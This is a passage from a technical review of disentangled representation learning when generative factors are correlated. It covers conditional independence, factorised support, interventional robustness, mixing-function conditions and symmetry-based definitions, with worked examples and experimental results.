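| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
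| MPI3D: two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Entanglement between the two correlated factors rose with the strength of their correlation on all three datasets, but the effect was large only on Shapes3D. The other factors stayed about as separate as before. When the correlation was weak, the models still largely separated the pair, so the architecture's biases can outweigh a small advantage in likelihood from entangling the two factors.

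The way the factors were entangled also fits the theory. In models trained on Shapes3D images where size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, two coordinates typically encoded both factors. One followed the line along which the two factors rise together, and the other followed the smaller variation across that line, like the sum and difference of height and foot length.

### Whether a code should keep the correlation

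A code that merges foot length and height into "size" may be reasonable if the goal is to model the data. It describes people more efficiently than two separate variables would, and sampling from it produces people with realistic proportions. The correlation also helps when the input is noisy. If someone's feet are partly hidden but their height is clearly visible, their height is evidence about the length of their feet.

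Träuble and colleagues want to separate correlated factors because the correlation may not hold where the code is used. Foot length and height both depend on age and sex, so a code learned from adults of one sex may fit other people badly. They also want a model that can change one factor alone, as a person can when imagining someone of the same height with longer feet. Their third reason is fairness. If one of the correlated factors is a protected characteristic such as sex, a decision based on the other factor's coordinate will partly depend on that characteristic. In their experiments, a measure of this unfairness rose with the correlation.

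Their own results weaken the argument about imagining new combinations. They tested an entangled Shapes3D model on images that paired a large object with a viewing angle never seen with large objects in training. The model reconstructed these images correctly, and their codes extended the regular grid formed by the training images' codes. A code that mixes two factors can therefore still represent combinations absent from training, but it has no single coordinate that a user could adjust to change just one factor.

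#### Repair with labels or paired images

The entangled code had kept the information, so a little supervision could separate it. Träuble and colleagues labelled 100 images with their size and viewing angle, found the two coordinates that mattered most for these factors, and replaced them with a linear prediction of the factors. The entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. Using 10,000 labels instead of 100 lowered the first score only slightly further, to 0.15, and did not improve the second. Linear prediction failed in some cases where the mixture involved more than two coordinates or where a factor, such as colour, had no natural order. Nonlinear prediction did better in those cases.

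Their other remedy used pairs of images that differ in one factor, with no label for which factor differs. During training, the method estimates which coordinates the two images share and makes the encoder return the same values for them. These models often achieved perfect disentanglement scores, however strong the correlation. The pairs preserved the correlation, because when a correlated factor changed, its new value came from the range that was normal given the other factor. The change was usually tiny, but it still provided evidence that one factor can change while the other stays fixed, which single images do not provide.

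### Independence once a factor is known

Labels do not help if the training objective still requires the parts of the code to be independent. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* for a code whose parts, z₁ and z₂, represent two labelled factors, s₁ and s₂. If the factors share information and the parts share none, at least one part must be missing information about its factor, because two parts that each determined their factor would share at least as much information as the factors do. In the fruit example, two such parts would share at least 0.28 bits. The code (c₁, d) avoids this only because neither of its parts records colour on its own.

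The loss in accuracy was measured in a linear problem that can be solved exactly. Two Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.8 during training, and the learner must estimate both from a noisy measurement of each. After training, the correlation drops to zero.

| Training objective | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 | Estimate of s₁ from the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
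| Accuracy only | 91.9% | 87.6% | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ |
| Accuracy, with independent parts | 69.8% | 65.0% | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ |
| Accuracy, with conditionally independent parts | 90.9% | 90.9% | x₁ |

The learner trained only for accuracy uses the measurement of one factor to correct for noise in the other, which helps until the correlation disappears. Forced independence makes the learner subtract part of x₂ from its estimate of s₁, which removes information about s₁ and does badly in both settings. The learner in the last row loses no accuracy when the correlation changes. In this example, encoding the correlation puts the accuracy-only learner one percentage point ahead of it in training and 3.3 points behind it after the change.

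The condition in the last row requires z₁ and z₂ to be independent among cases with the same value of s₁, and also among cases with the same value of s₂. In symbols, I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0. The parts may share only the information that the factors share. The code (c₁, c₂) passes because among bananas, for example, c₁ never varies, so it carries no information about c₂. The code (c₁, d) fails because among yellow fruit c₁ and d determine each other.

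Funke and colleagues extended the method to neural networks by training the encoder against a discriminator, as FactorVAE does, but shuffling parts of the representation only between images that have the same value of one factor. They tried it on photographs of celebrities, sampled so that most men were smiling and most women were not. An ordinary classifier got 49% of the rare unsmiling men wrong, while the conditional method got 25% wrong. The method works only for factors with discrete values, and someone has to label those factors and decide which correlations the model should not rely on.

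#### Minimal and sufficient parts

Almudévar and Ortega define disentanglement in terms of conditional independence. In their fruit example, the part of the representation that records shape must contain no further information about colour once the shape is known. Requiring it to contain no information about colour at all would force it to lose information about shape, because a fruit's shape indicates its probable colour.

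Their definition uses two conditions from information theory. Let X be the input, Y a factor and Z the part of the code meant to hold Y.

- Z is *minimal* if I(Z; X | Y) = 0. Once the factor is known, the part reveals nothing else about the input.
- Z is *sufficient* if I(Y; X | Z) = 0. Once the part is known, the input reveals nothing more about the factor.

Two theorems connect these conditions to the older lists of properties. By Theorem 1, once a minimal part's factor is known, the part is unaffected by the other factors and by nuisances such as the background. This extends modularity to cover dependent factors and nuisances. By Theorem 2, a part is sufficient if and only if the whole code contains all the information about the factor and the rest of the code adds nothing to what this part provides. This corresponds to explicitness together with completeness.

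The converse of Theorem 1 does not hold. Suppose one coin flip decides the fruit's size, an independent flip decides its background, and a part of the representation records the fruit's shape and whether the two flips agree. The part reveals nothing about size alone or background alone, so it passes both separate tests, but it is not minimal because it depends on the two together. Almudévar and Ortega give such joint effects as one reason to measure minimality directly.

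They score minimality as the share of a part's information that concerns its factor, I(Z; Y)/I(Z; X), and sufficiency as the share of the factor's information that the part holds, I(Z; Y)/I(Y; X). They match each part with its best factor for minimality, and each factor with its best part for sufficiency. The code (c₁, c₂) scores 1 on both. In (c₁, d), the coordinate d has a minimality of 0 because it carries no information about shape alone or colour alone. The best single coordinate for colour is c₁, with a sufficiency of 0.28. The code (c₁, d) therefore averages 0.5 for minimality and 0.64 for sufficiency, so these scores correctly rank it below (c₁, c₂), while total correlation ranks it above.

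In tests on 36 encoders for each of three datasets, sufficiency predicted how accurately a classifier could recover a factor from a single coordinate, even when the researchers made the factors more dependent. This is partly built into the definition, since sufficiency measures how much one coordinate reveals about a factor. The result for minimality is more informative, because minimality consistently tracked a separate measure of whether a coordinate stays the same when other factors change. Both scores need labelled factors. Because they sort values into bins, they also can't serve directly as training objectives and become impractical for parts with many dimensions.

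Both conditions also weaken as the correlation approaches 1. If every banana were yellow and nothing else was, a part of the representation that recorded colour would be a minimal and sufficient record of shape, and no statistic of the fruit could distinguish the two factors.

### Every combination possible, but not equally likely

Another replacement for independence depends only on which combinations of values can occur, not on how often they do. The *support* of a distribution is the set of values it can produce. A code has *independent support*, also called factorised support, if every value of one coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. Independent coordinates always have independent support, and strongly correlated coordinates can have it too. The code (c₁, c₂) meets the condition because green bananas and lemons exist, however rare they are.

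Wang and Jordan (2021) derived the condition in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* from a causal definition, under which the parts of a disentangled code represent features that do not cause one another. Such features can still be correlated through a common cause. For example, an animal's genes influence both its fur colour and its size. Wang and Jordan assume that the common cause can make some values more or less likely but can't make any of them impossible. Under this assumption, a disentangled code must have independent support (Theorem 9).

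The test for violations rescales each coordinate to run from 0 to 1 and compares the region the codes occupy with the full box of possible combinations. The score is the largest distance from any point in the box to its nearest real code. For two factors that fill a square evenly, the correct code scores 0. Rotating the code by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond that leaves the corners of the box empty, which raises the score to about 0.35. Unlike tests of minimality and sufficiency, this test needs no labels.

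Testing for independent support can reject a code but not confirm one. The mixed code (c₁, d) passes because it also produces all four combinations. Wang and Jordan prove that, for coordinates with bounded ranges, independent support identifies the code under further conditions. Those conditions have to rule out the transformation that turned two uniform factors into two other independent uniform coordinates, because the resulting code also fills the square.

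The assumption about common causes can fail too. Wang and Jordan treat "the animal is a rabbit" and "the background is the sea" as entangled features, because one rules out the other. But most people would call animal and background separate factors, and could easily picture a rabbit in front of the sea. In a sample of celebrity photographs Wang and Jordan used for another experiment, moustaches and goatees appeared only on men, so a code that recorded sex and facial hair separately would fail the test.

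#### Training for factorised support

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) reached the same condition separately in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, by looking for a weaker assumption than independence. In their example, photographs usually show cows on grass and camels on sand. A cow on sand is unlikely but possible, so animal and background have factorised support.

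To compute their training penalty, they recombine the coordinates of the codes for a batch of images in every possible way and measure the distance from each recombined code to the nearest real one. The penalty is the largest of these distances, which is a *Hausdorff distance*, a standard measure of how far apart two sets are. If a batch contains only the codes (0, 0) and (1, 1), the recombinations include (0, 1) and (1, 0), each at distance 1 from the nearest real code. The penalty stays at 1 until both combinations appear in the batch, then falls to 0, however often they occur.

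Roth and colleagues apply the penalty to two coordinates at a time and add up the results, because requiring every combination of many factors at once would be unrealistic. The six factors of Shapes3D have far more combinations than fit in a batch, but any two of them have at most 150. A separate reconstruction term stops the encoder from reducing the penalty to zero by giving every image the same code.

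They trained more than 20,000 models, some with this penalty alone and some with it added to existing methods. The following figures are median modularity scores out of 100 on Shapes3D for models trained on correlated images and tested on uncorrelated ones.

| Correlation in the training data | β-VAE | Support penalty alone | β-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 78.3 | 91.2 |
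| One pair of factors | 71.6 | 77.8 | 80.9 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.5 | 47.9 |
| One factor correlated with all others | 38.0 | 46.2 | 63.5 |

The penalty helped in every setting, but correlation still lowered the models' scores. On dSprites, a single correlated pair reduced the combined method's score from 49.9 to 19.7. One likely reason is that the training data hardly met the assumption. Roth and colleagues set σ to 0.1 for the correlated pairs, which makes a complete mismatch between two factors about e⁵⁰ times less likely than a match, so some theoretically possible combinations did not occur in practice.

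They also found that raising β in a β-VAE moved the code closer to factorised support, yet made disentanglement worse when the factors were correlated. Independence implies factorised support, so pushing strongly towards independence achieves it, but with a code that separates the correlated factors less well.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* reports a smaller drop in score with a related method. The method mixes parts of the codes of different images and trains the model so that the mixtures yield valid images, without penalising correlation between the parts. On Shapes3D, with the same value of σ, it scored 0.84 on a 0-to-1 scale without correlation and about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. Each figure averages only three runs, and the drop is smaller than the variation between runs. The models also differ in other ways from those of Roth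 and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

### Correlations hidden within a label

Conditional independence works only if the known factor accounts for everything that its part of the code should hold. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, studied what happens when it does not. Their example is a program that recognises activities from motion sensors. The label "walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, which Hu and Chen call *modes*, and users differ in which mode they prefer. Suppose two users walk equally often, but one strolls 90% of the time and the other 10%. Even among recordings labelled "walking", the pace carries about 0.53 bits of information about who is walking.

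The activity part of the code needs to record pace, because brisk walking is easy to confuse with running. But if training requires the activity part and the user part to be independent given the label "walking", one of them must lose information. Hu and Chen prove this by extending an argument from Funke and colleagues. Conditioning on the activity label therefore fails in the same way as plain independence, but within a single activity rather than across activities.

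They instead require independence given the mode. Because the modes are unlabelled, their method, *CoDID*, alternates between clustering the codes and using the clusters to separate the factors. Mistakes can compound, because a cluster that mixes two modes causes the code to lose the difference between them, which makes the next clustering worse. To limit this, the method learns weights that relax the independence requirement where it would destroy information, and uses the same weights to decide which clusters to split.

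One of their tests was to classify coloured digits as even or odd. In training, each digit appeared in its usual colour, one of two, 90% of the time, and digits of the same parity could have different usual colours. The table gives accuracy on test images with the training correlations, with no correlations, and with the training correlations reversed.

| What training required of the parts | Same correlations | No correlations | Reversed correlations |
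|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 95.4% | 88.1% | 79.2% |
| Independence | 67.8% | 62.3% | 56.9% |
| Independence given the label | 70.9% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| Factorised support | 91.2% | 78.9% | 66.5% |
| Independence given the discovered mode (CoDID) | 95.4% | 89.9% | 85.2% |

Both methods that forced independence did far worse than ordinary training, even on images like those they had trained on. CoDID's code predicted parity much better than either method's, although its two parts shared more information (0.30 on the study's measure, compared with 0.22 and 0.24). Low shared information was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the code.

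Requiring independence given the labels can also reduce accuracy on factors that have no modes. In a synthetic test with four factors and the correlations reversed, a model with ordinary training predicted one such factor with 99.4% accuracy. Adding the requirement reduced this to 47.6%, because the factor was correlated with another factor's hidden modes. With CoDID, accuracy was 99.9%.

Across seven datasets, CoDID was on average 7.8 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method. The severe losses in accuracy from conditioning on labels came from datasets in which Hu and Chen had built strong hidden correlations. On four sets of sensor recordings with naturally occurring correlations, conditioning on labels was within about a point of ordinary training on three and six points better on the fourth.

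It is also unclear how much of CoDID's advantage comes from finding the true modes. Its clusters matched the real digits with 82% accuracy, but on photographs of dogs, where the modes were breeds, accuracy was only 26%. CoDID still beat its best competitor on the dog photographs by 12 points, its largest margin on any dataset.

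## Independent mechanisms in place of independent values

Height and foot length are correlated, but each affects a picture of a person in its own way. This suggests applying "independent" to how each factor acts on the observation instead of to the factors' values. The idea comes from causal inference, where the principle of *independent mechanisms* describes a system as a set of autonomous processes, each of which can be changed without changing the others. Researchers have used this principle to define disentanglement in terms of the causes of the factors and in terms of the derivatives of the mixing function.

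### Factors that share causes

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, define disentanglement first for the process that generates the data and only then for a code. In their model, each factor zᵢ depends on some common causes and on its own noise, and the factors together produce the observation x:

zᵢ = fᵢ(common causes, nᵢ) and x = g(z₁, …, z_K, nₓ).

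In a disentangled process, the noise variables are independent of one another. The factors may share causes but may not cause one another, as in Wang and Jordan's later definition.

Their example is a robot that learns to grasp objects made on a 3D printer. The printer's limitations make some shapes more common in certain colours, so shape and colour are correlated. But repainting an object doesn't change its shape. A robot that has to grasp objects of any colour needs features that describe shape and stay the same when the colour changes.

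The definition relies on the difference between observing a value and setting it. In the pile of fruit from the previous section, we can treat a fruit's species as the common cause of its shape and colour. Among the yellow fruit, 80% are banana-shaped. If someone paints the whole pile yellow, the share of banana-shaped fruit in the pile stays at half. In symbols, p(shape | do(yellow)) = p(shape), where *do* marks a value set from outside.

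### Setting a factor by hand

The same operation tests a code. If a coordinate records one factor, it should stay put when someone holds that factor fixed and changes all the others. Suter and colleagues turned this into the *interventional robustness score*, which takes four steps for a given coordinate and factor:

1. Set the factor to some value and note the coordinate's average.
2. Set the other factors too, choosing the values that move the coordinate furthest from that average.
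3. Average this largest shift over the factor's values, weighted by how often each occurs.
4. Divide by the largest shift from the coordinate's overall average when every factor may change, and subtract the result from 1.

A score of 1 means nothing else changes the coordinate. The coordinate is taken to represent the factor with the highest score.

In the fruit example, the variable d is 1 for lemons and green bananas and 0 for other fruit. Painting everything yellow makes d equal to 0 for the banana-shaped half and 1 for the rest, so its average is 0.5. Setting the shape as well moves d to 0 or 1, a shift of 0.5. The average of d in the original pile is 0.2, and the value furthest from that is 1, a shift of 0.8. The score is therefore 1 − 0.5/0.8, or about 0.38, and fixing shape instead of colour gives the same result. A coordinate that records colour alone scores 1, although the independence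 test ranked d above it.

Nobody has to repaint any fruit to compute the score. Because no factor causes another, a researcher with labelled data can calculate the effect of setting one factor by averaging over the usual distribution of the rest:

p(x | do(zⱼ)) = ∫ p(x | zⱼ, other factors) p(other factors).

The calculation needs some examples of every combination. If the printer never made red cubes, the data can't show how the encoder would respond to one.

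Suter and colleagues scored the coordinates of five autoencoders on the factors of dSprites. One coordinate rose almost linearly with the sprite's size. It ranked in the top third on a score based on mutual information and in the top 18% on one based on how useful it was for predicting each factor. It ranked in the bottom 4% for robustness, because changing the sprite's position or orientation could change it considerably. The other two scores are calculated one factor at a time, and the influence of each of these factors was too noisy to stand out alone. The robustness score is based on the worst case, so a single rare combination of factor values can lower it. This makes it suitable for applications in which a rare failure is serious, and Suter and colleagues recommend using it alongside the older scores.

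### Factors that act on different pixels

The robustness score evaluates a finished code with the help of labels. Conditions on the mixing function could do more, because they might single out the factors from unlabelled images. The derivative ∂g/∂zᵢ lists how fast each pixel changes as factor i changes. The strictest condition in *Mechanistic Independence*, called *Type D* for "disjoint", requires that for every pixel k and every two factors i and j,

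(∂gₖ/∂zᵢ)(∂gₖ/∂zⱼ) = 0.

In other words, no pixel responds to two factors at once.

Take a white bar on a black background, with each end of the bar partly covering one pixel. Let a and b be the brightness of the left and right end pixels, each between 0 and 1. If the factors are the positions of the two ends, measured outwards, their derivatives are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pixel-by-pixel product is (0, 0), so the condition holds. Now describe the same bar by its size s and its position p, so that

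a = s − p and b = s + p.

Growing the bar brightens both end pixels, while moving it right darkens the left one and brightens the right one. The derivatives are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Their elementwise product is (−1, 1), so the condition fails. A learner restricted to Type D would return the positions of the two ends, even if the dataset's maker had listed size and position.

The theorem for Type D assumes that the true factors satisfy the condition and that no factor splits into smaller pieces that act on separate pixels. It also assumes that the learned decoder reproduces the images and satisfies the same condition. Each learned part then matches one true factor, up to the order of the parts and any reversible transformation within a part. This is because the learned parts act on separate pixels, so a true factor that influenced two of them would split into two pieces acting on separate pixels,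 contrary to the assumption that no factor does.

The argument requires only that, from any possible state, each factor can vary a little while the others stay fixed, so the factors' values can be correlated. The rotations that leave a Gaussian distribution unchanged are not a problem either, because a rotated coordinate changes the pixels of both factors. The result holds for small changes and extends to the whole range of states under conditions that any convex region meets.

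The same framework has three weaker conditions, all implied by Type D:

- *Type M* lets the factors' sets of pixels overlap, as long as neither set contains the other.
- *Type S* counts the nonzero derivatives and requires that every code that mixes the factors have more of them.
- *Type H₂* requires the mixed second derivatives ∂²g/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ to be zero, which makes the image a sum of one picture per factor. Types H₃ and above make the same demand of higher derivatives.

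An image with five pixel values, (z₁, z₁, z₁ + z₂, z₂, z₂), violates Type D because both factors affect the middle pixel. The pixel values have six nonzero derivatives with respect to the factors. Replacing one factor's direction with a mixture of the two can cancel the effect on the middle pixel, but the mixture then affects the other four, so the total rises to at least seven and Type S holds. When each factor is a single number, Type S holds whenever the factors share less than half of their pixels.

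For each of these conditions, a theorem shows that the factors can be recovered up to the same ambiguity as in Type D, again without assuming independent values, but Types M and H₂ need additional assumptions. For Type H₂, the factors' effects must be sufficiently nonlinear, because an image that is linear in the factors can also be written as a sum of the effects of linear mixtures of them.

Training a network to meet the conditions is hard. Minimising the count in Type S directly is intractable, so the paper tested a substitute penalty on 120 models trained on synthetic data. The penalty worked when the factors shared few outputs, but training got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew. In another test, on pictures of two balls that never overlapped, a decoder that added one picture per ball separated the balls almost perfectly, scoring 99.6 out of 100.

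In that test, each factor was a whole ball. A ball's position and colour change the same pixels, so they belong to one factor, and the theorem allows a representation to mix them in any reversible way. The conditions are therefore well suited to separating objects, but in a scene with a single coloured ball they could not separate position from colour.

### Perpendicular effects

*Functional orthogonality*, the condition in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tolerates more overlap. It adds up the products over all the pixels and requires only the total to be zero:

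Σₖ (∂gₖ/∂zᵢ)(∂gₖ/∂zⱼ) = 0.

The first of Allen's two conditions is that changes to different factors must move the image in perpendicular directions. Size and position satisfy it, because the dot product of their effects is −1 + 1 = 0, but so do the two ends of the bar. We therefore can't choose between the two descriptions from perpendicular effects alone. More generally, *Mechanistic Independence* notes that even if the mixing function preserves distances, orthogonality identifies the factors only up to an affine transformation, which may include a rotation.

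Making the choice requires a condition on the factors' values. Earlier work on perpendicular effects assumed that the values are independent. Proposition 1 of the 2026 paper keeps that assumption and requires that at most one factor be Gaussian. Proposition 2 replaces independence with the requirement that the factors have bounded ranges and that every combination of their values is possible, which is the independent-support condition from the previous section. Both propositions show that each factor can be recovered up to order and a reversible rescaling of its coordinate.

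Suppose the bar's size s varies from 0.4 to 0.6 and its position p from −0.2 to 0.2, in every combination. Either end pixel's brightness can then fall to 0.2, but only when the other's is 0.6. The two ends therefore violate the condition on combinations, and functional orthogonality selects size and position. If the ends vary freely instead, functional orthogonality selects the ends. Type D selects the ends in both cases. Two definitions that replace independent values with independent mechanisms can therefore select different factors for the same images.

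The same reasoning applies to a ball on a field. Changing its horizontal and vertical coordinates moves it in perpendicular directions, but so does changing its distance and direction from a fixed point. A rectangular field favours the horizontal and vertical coordinates because all their combinations occur. For the same reason, a field shaped like a quarter of a ring would favour distance and direction.

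Proposition 2 also needs a less intuitive assumption: if two models both satisfy orthogonality and produce the same images, changing several factors together can't reveal a difference in the models' directions that changing each factor separately would leave hidden. The translation between the two models' codes maps one box of possible values onto the other and sends edges to edges. Only one factor varies along an edge, and there the directions of the two models must line up. The assumption extends this alignment to the interior of the box. The paper defends the assumption by arguing that a difference visible only under joint changes would be "a mechanism belonging to no factor". But the assumption concerns every pair of models in the allowed class, so nobody can check it by inspecting one dataset.

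The researchers tested the theory by training 720 reversible networks on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors. The data were constructed to meet the theory's main conditions, so the test was a favourable one. Penalising effects that weren't perpendicular greatly improved the recovery of the factors, by about the same amount whether the factors' values were independent or dependent.

A test on standard image datasets weakened the pressure towards perpendicular effects by replacing a β-VAE's diagonal encoder noise with a more flexible distribution. The average modularity score over ten seeds fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. This supports Allen's explanation of why variational autoencoders disentangle. However, the factors in both datasets are independent, so the result doesn't show what happens to dependent factors in images.

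### Lighting, shadows and hidden objects

Many ordinary factors violate all of these conditions. Suppose a lamp of brightness ℓ lights a white wall with a grey patch that reflects a fraction r of the light. The wall pixel has brightness ℓ and the patch pixel has brightness ℓr. The derivatives of the two pixels are (1, r) with respect to ℓ and (0, ℓ) with respect to r. Their dot product is ℓr, which is positive because turning up the lamp and repainting the patch a lighter grey both brighten the patch pixel, so the two effects aren't perpendicular. They aren't additive either, because the same change in r brightens the patch pixel more under a brighter lamp.

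| Factors | Disjoint pixels (D) | Limited overlap (M and S) | No mixed second derivative (H₂) | Perpendicular effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right ends of a bar | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Size and position of a bar | no | no | yes | yes |
| Two factors sharing one pixel of five | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lamp brightness and patch shade | no | no | no | no |

A learner that requires each factor to affect a disjoint set of pixels would describe the last scene by the brightness of the wall and the brightness of the patch, but the patch's brightness depends on both the lamp and the shade. Lighting and shape cause a similar problem because the brightness of a curved surface depends on the angle at which light strikes it. Both factors change the same pixels, and the effect of each depends on the other.

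Separating whole objects is easier but also has limits. According to *Mechanistic Independence*, shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion all violate Type D, and generally Type H₂ as well. Type H₂ permits a semi-transparent object only if colours add exactly and light doesn't bend. Type M allows shadows and partial occlusion, but it fails if an object is visible only through its reflection. When a large ball completely hides a small one, no condition on the mixing function can make the small ball's position recoverable, because the image is the same wherever the small ball is behind the large one. According to the paper, the guarantee still covers every state in which both balls are visible.

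*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* makes a stronger claim, that orthogonality is a criterion for what counts as a factor, so a dataset doesn't have to confirm it. This protects the theorem, but it also means that lamp brightness and patch shade are not two factors in these images, although a person could change either one without changing the other. Under the intervention test they are two factors, and a user who wants to control the lamp has reason to prefer that test.

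### When one factor causes another

The causal definition excludes pairs of factors like a child's age and height, because making a child older also makes the child taller. A coordinate that records height perfectly would still pass the hands-on test, in which the experimenter changes age while holding height fixed. But the formula for estimating the score from ordinary data would be invalid, because it averages over the usual heights as if setting the age didn't affect them.

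Conditions on the mixing function concern only how age and height affect the picture, not the causal link between them. The link matters for functional orthogonality only if it makes some combinations of values impossible. If one binary factor always determines another, two of the four combinations never occur, and according to the paper, no method could then separate the factors without further supervision. If the cause only makes one value of the other factor 90% likely, all four combinations occur and the condition holds.

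In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) allow the variables to cause one another and aim for a weaker form of disentanglement. Causal representation learning (CRL) tries to recover both the hidden variables and the causal links between them. In *block disentanglement*, a group of coordinates is a reversible function of a group of variables and does not depend on any variables outside that group.

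Their method compares datasets collected under different interventions. An intervention here changes the rule by which a variable responds to its causes and leaves the other variables' rules intact. The interventions may act on several variables at once, and the learner needn't know which ones. The block consists of all the variables that some intervention acts on, and the theorem places two conditions on it:

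- Every direct cause of a variable in the block must also be in the block.
- The differences that the interventions make must together span every direction within the block.

A calculation shows why the causes must be included. In suitable units, let age A be standard normal and let height H be normal with mean A and variance 1. Better nutrition then adds 1 to everyone's height. The logarithm of the new density divided by the old is H − A − ½. Its gradient is 1 for height and −1 for age, so the ratio depends on both variables even though the intervention changed only the rule for height. A second intervention, which raises the average age by 1, has gradient 0 for height and 1 for age. Together, the two gradients span the block {age, height}.

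The theorem then guarantees that the learner can separate this block from, say, the background of the picture, if it reconstructs the images perfectly, knows the total number of variables and confines the differences between datasets to two coordinates. The guarantee doesn't extend to separating age from height, because any reversible transformation within the block is allowed, so the pairs (A, H) and (A, H − A) are equally acceptable. Recovering each variable separately in comparably general settings has required matched pairs of interventions that act on one variable at a time and cut its link to its causes.

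This version of the idea requires a rule to stay the same under an intervention. Making the children older changes their heights but not the rule that relates height to age, and that rule is the independent mechanism. The test by Suter and colleagues instead looks for a coordinate whose value doesn't change.

Acartürk and colleagues also tried the approach on videos of a simulated robot arm with six joints. They trained the network to confine the differences between datasets to a designated part of its code. With a 32-coordinate code, that part explained 61% of the variance in the joint angles, compared with 23% when they trained the network for reconstruction alone. The whole code explained 67% instead of 77%, so some information about the joint angles was lost. The videos violated several of the theorem's assumptions, since successive frames were dependent and joints other than the target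 also moved. The result is therefore evidence that the training method can be useful outside the theory, but it doesn't test the theorem.

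## Disentangling as equivariance to a product of symmetries

The conditions on the mixing function concern how pixels respond to small changes in the factors. The 2018 definition by Higgins and colleagues starts instead from transformations of the world, such as moving an object one column to the right, and requires each kind of transformation to change its own part of the code. They took the idea from physicists, who learn about objects by studying the transformations that leave some of their properties unchanged. In 1962, for example, Gell-Mann predicted a new particle from a scheme that classified known particles by their symmetries, and experimenters observed it in 1964.

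### Groups, actions and products

A *group* is a set of transformations that contains the result of carrying out any two members in succession, the transformation that does nothing, and an inverse that undoes each member. In the grid scene, the ten column shifts from 0 to 9 form a group called the *cyclic group* C₁₀. Because the grid wraps around, a shift of 7 followed by a shift of 5 equals a shift of 2, and a shift of 3 undoes a shift of 7. The row shifts and the hue shifts have the same structure.

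An *action* specifies what each transformation in a group does to each member of a set. One group can act on several sets. For example, a shift of three columns changes the state (4, 7, 2) to (7, 7, 2), and it also moves the object's pixels in a picture. If g is a transformation and w is a state, g·w is the transformed state.

The *direct product* G = Gₓ × G_y × G_c combines the three groups. Each of its 1,000 members consists of one column shift, one row shift and one hue shift. Transformations from different groups commute, so moving the object and then recolouring it gives the same state as recolouring it first.

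Order can still matter within one of the groups. In their 2022 review, Higgins and colleagues describe three tables, each holding a cube and a pyramid. The result of two rearrangements of the cubes can depend on their order, but rearranging the cubes before the pyramids gives the same result as rearranging them after. The cube and pyramid rearrangements therefore form a direct product. The flips and quarter-turns of a square picture do not, because flipping and then turning gives a different picture from turning and then flipping.

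### The three conditions

Let W be the set of world states and Z the space of codes. The function f turns a state into a code in two steps, by rendering the state as a picture and then encoding the picture. Suppose a group G = G₁ × … × Gₙ acts on W. Higgins and colleagues call the code disentangled, with respect to this way of decomposing G, if it meets three conditions:

1. G also acts on Z.
2. The function f is equivariant, meaning that g·f(w) = f(g·w) for every transformation g and every state w.
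3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ, and only the transformations in Gᵢ change the part Zᵢ.

The first two conditions make a code equivariant, and the third makes it disentangled. The code (column, row, hue) meets all three. If an object's code is (3, 7, 2), moving the object one column and encoding it again gives (4, 7, 2), the same result as adding 1 to the first number of the original code.

Equivariance alone is easy to achieve. Any code that loses no information about the state is equivariant, including the raw pixels, because we can define the action on codes by finding the state that a code represents, transforming it and encoding the result. A code that loses information may not be equivariant. Suppose a code records only whether the object is in columns 0 to 4. A step to the right leaves this code unchanged if the object is in column 2, but changes it if the object is in column 4. The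 code is the same before both steps, so no rule for transforming it could give both results.

The third condition is the most demanding, but how much it excludes depends on what counts as a part. When codes are vectors, Higgins and colleagues require the parts to be *subspaces*, such as lines or planes through the origin, which together make up the whole space. Without such a restriction, the condition would exclude very little, because we could take any code that loses no information, label each of its values with a column, row and hue, and call the labels its parts.

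A stricter version, *linear disentanglement*, also requires each transformation to act on its part linearly, by multiplying it by a matrix. Higgins and colleagues argue that an agent with such a representation could learn to predict the effects of transformations more efficiently. Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues (2022) restate this version with the group acting directly on the observations in *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement*. They consider their formulation more practical and show that the two are equivalent under mild conditions.

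### Shifts as rotations

The code (column, row, hue) satisfies the plain definition but not the linear one. A step from column 0 to column 1 has to turn 0 into 1, but every linear map sends 0 to 0. Choosing other numbers for the columns doesn't help. A linear map on a single real number multiplies it by some constant k. Ten steps bring the object back to where it started, so k¹⁰ = 1 and k must be 1 or −1. The ten columns would then have at most two values between them. A linear code therefore needs more than one real number for each factor.

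Higgins and colleagues give a code that works. With x for the column, y for the row, c for the hue and N for the number of values each can take, it is

f(x, y, c) = (e^(2πix/N), e^(2πiy/N), e^(2πic/N)).

Each entry is a complex number on a circle of radius 1. The number e^(iθ) is the point at angle θ, with real coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Moving the object one column to the right multiplies the first entry by a fixed number and leaves the others alone:

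e^(2πi(x+1)/N) = e^(2πi/N) · e^(2πix/N).

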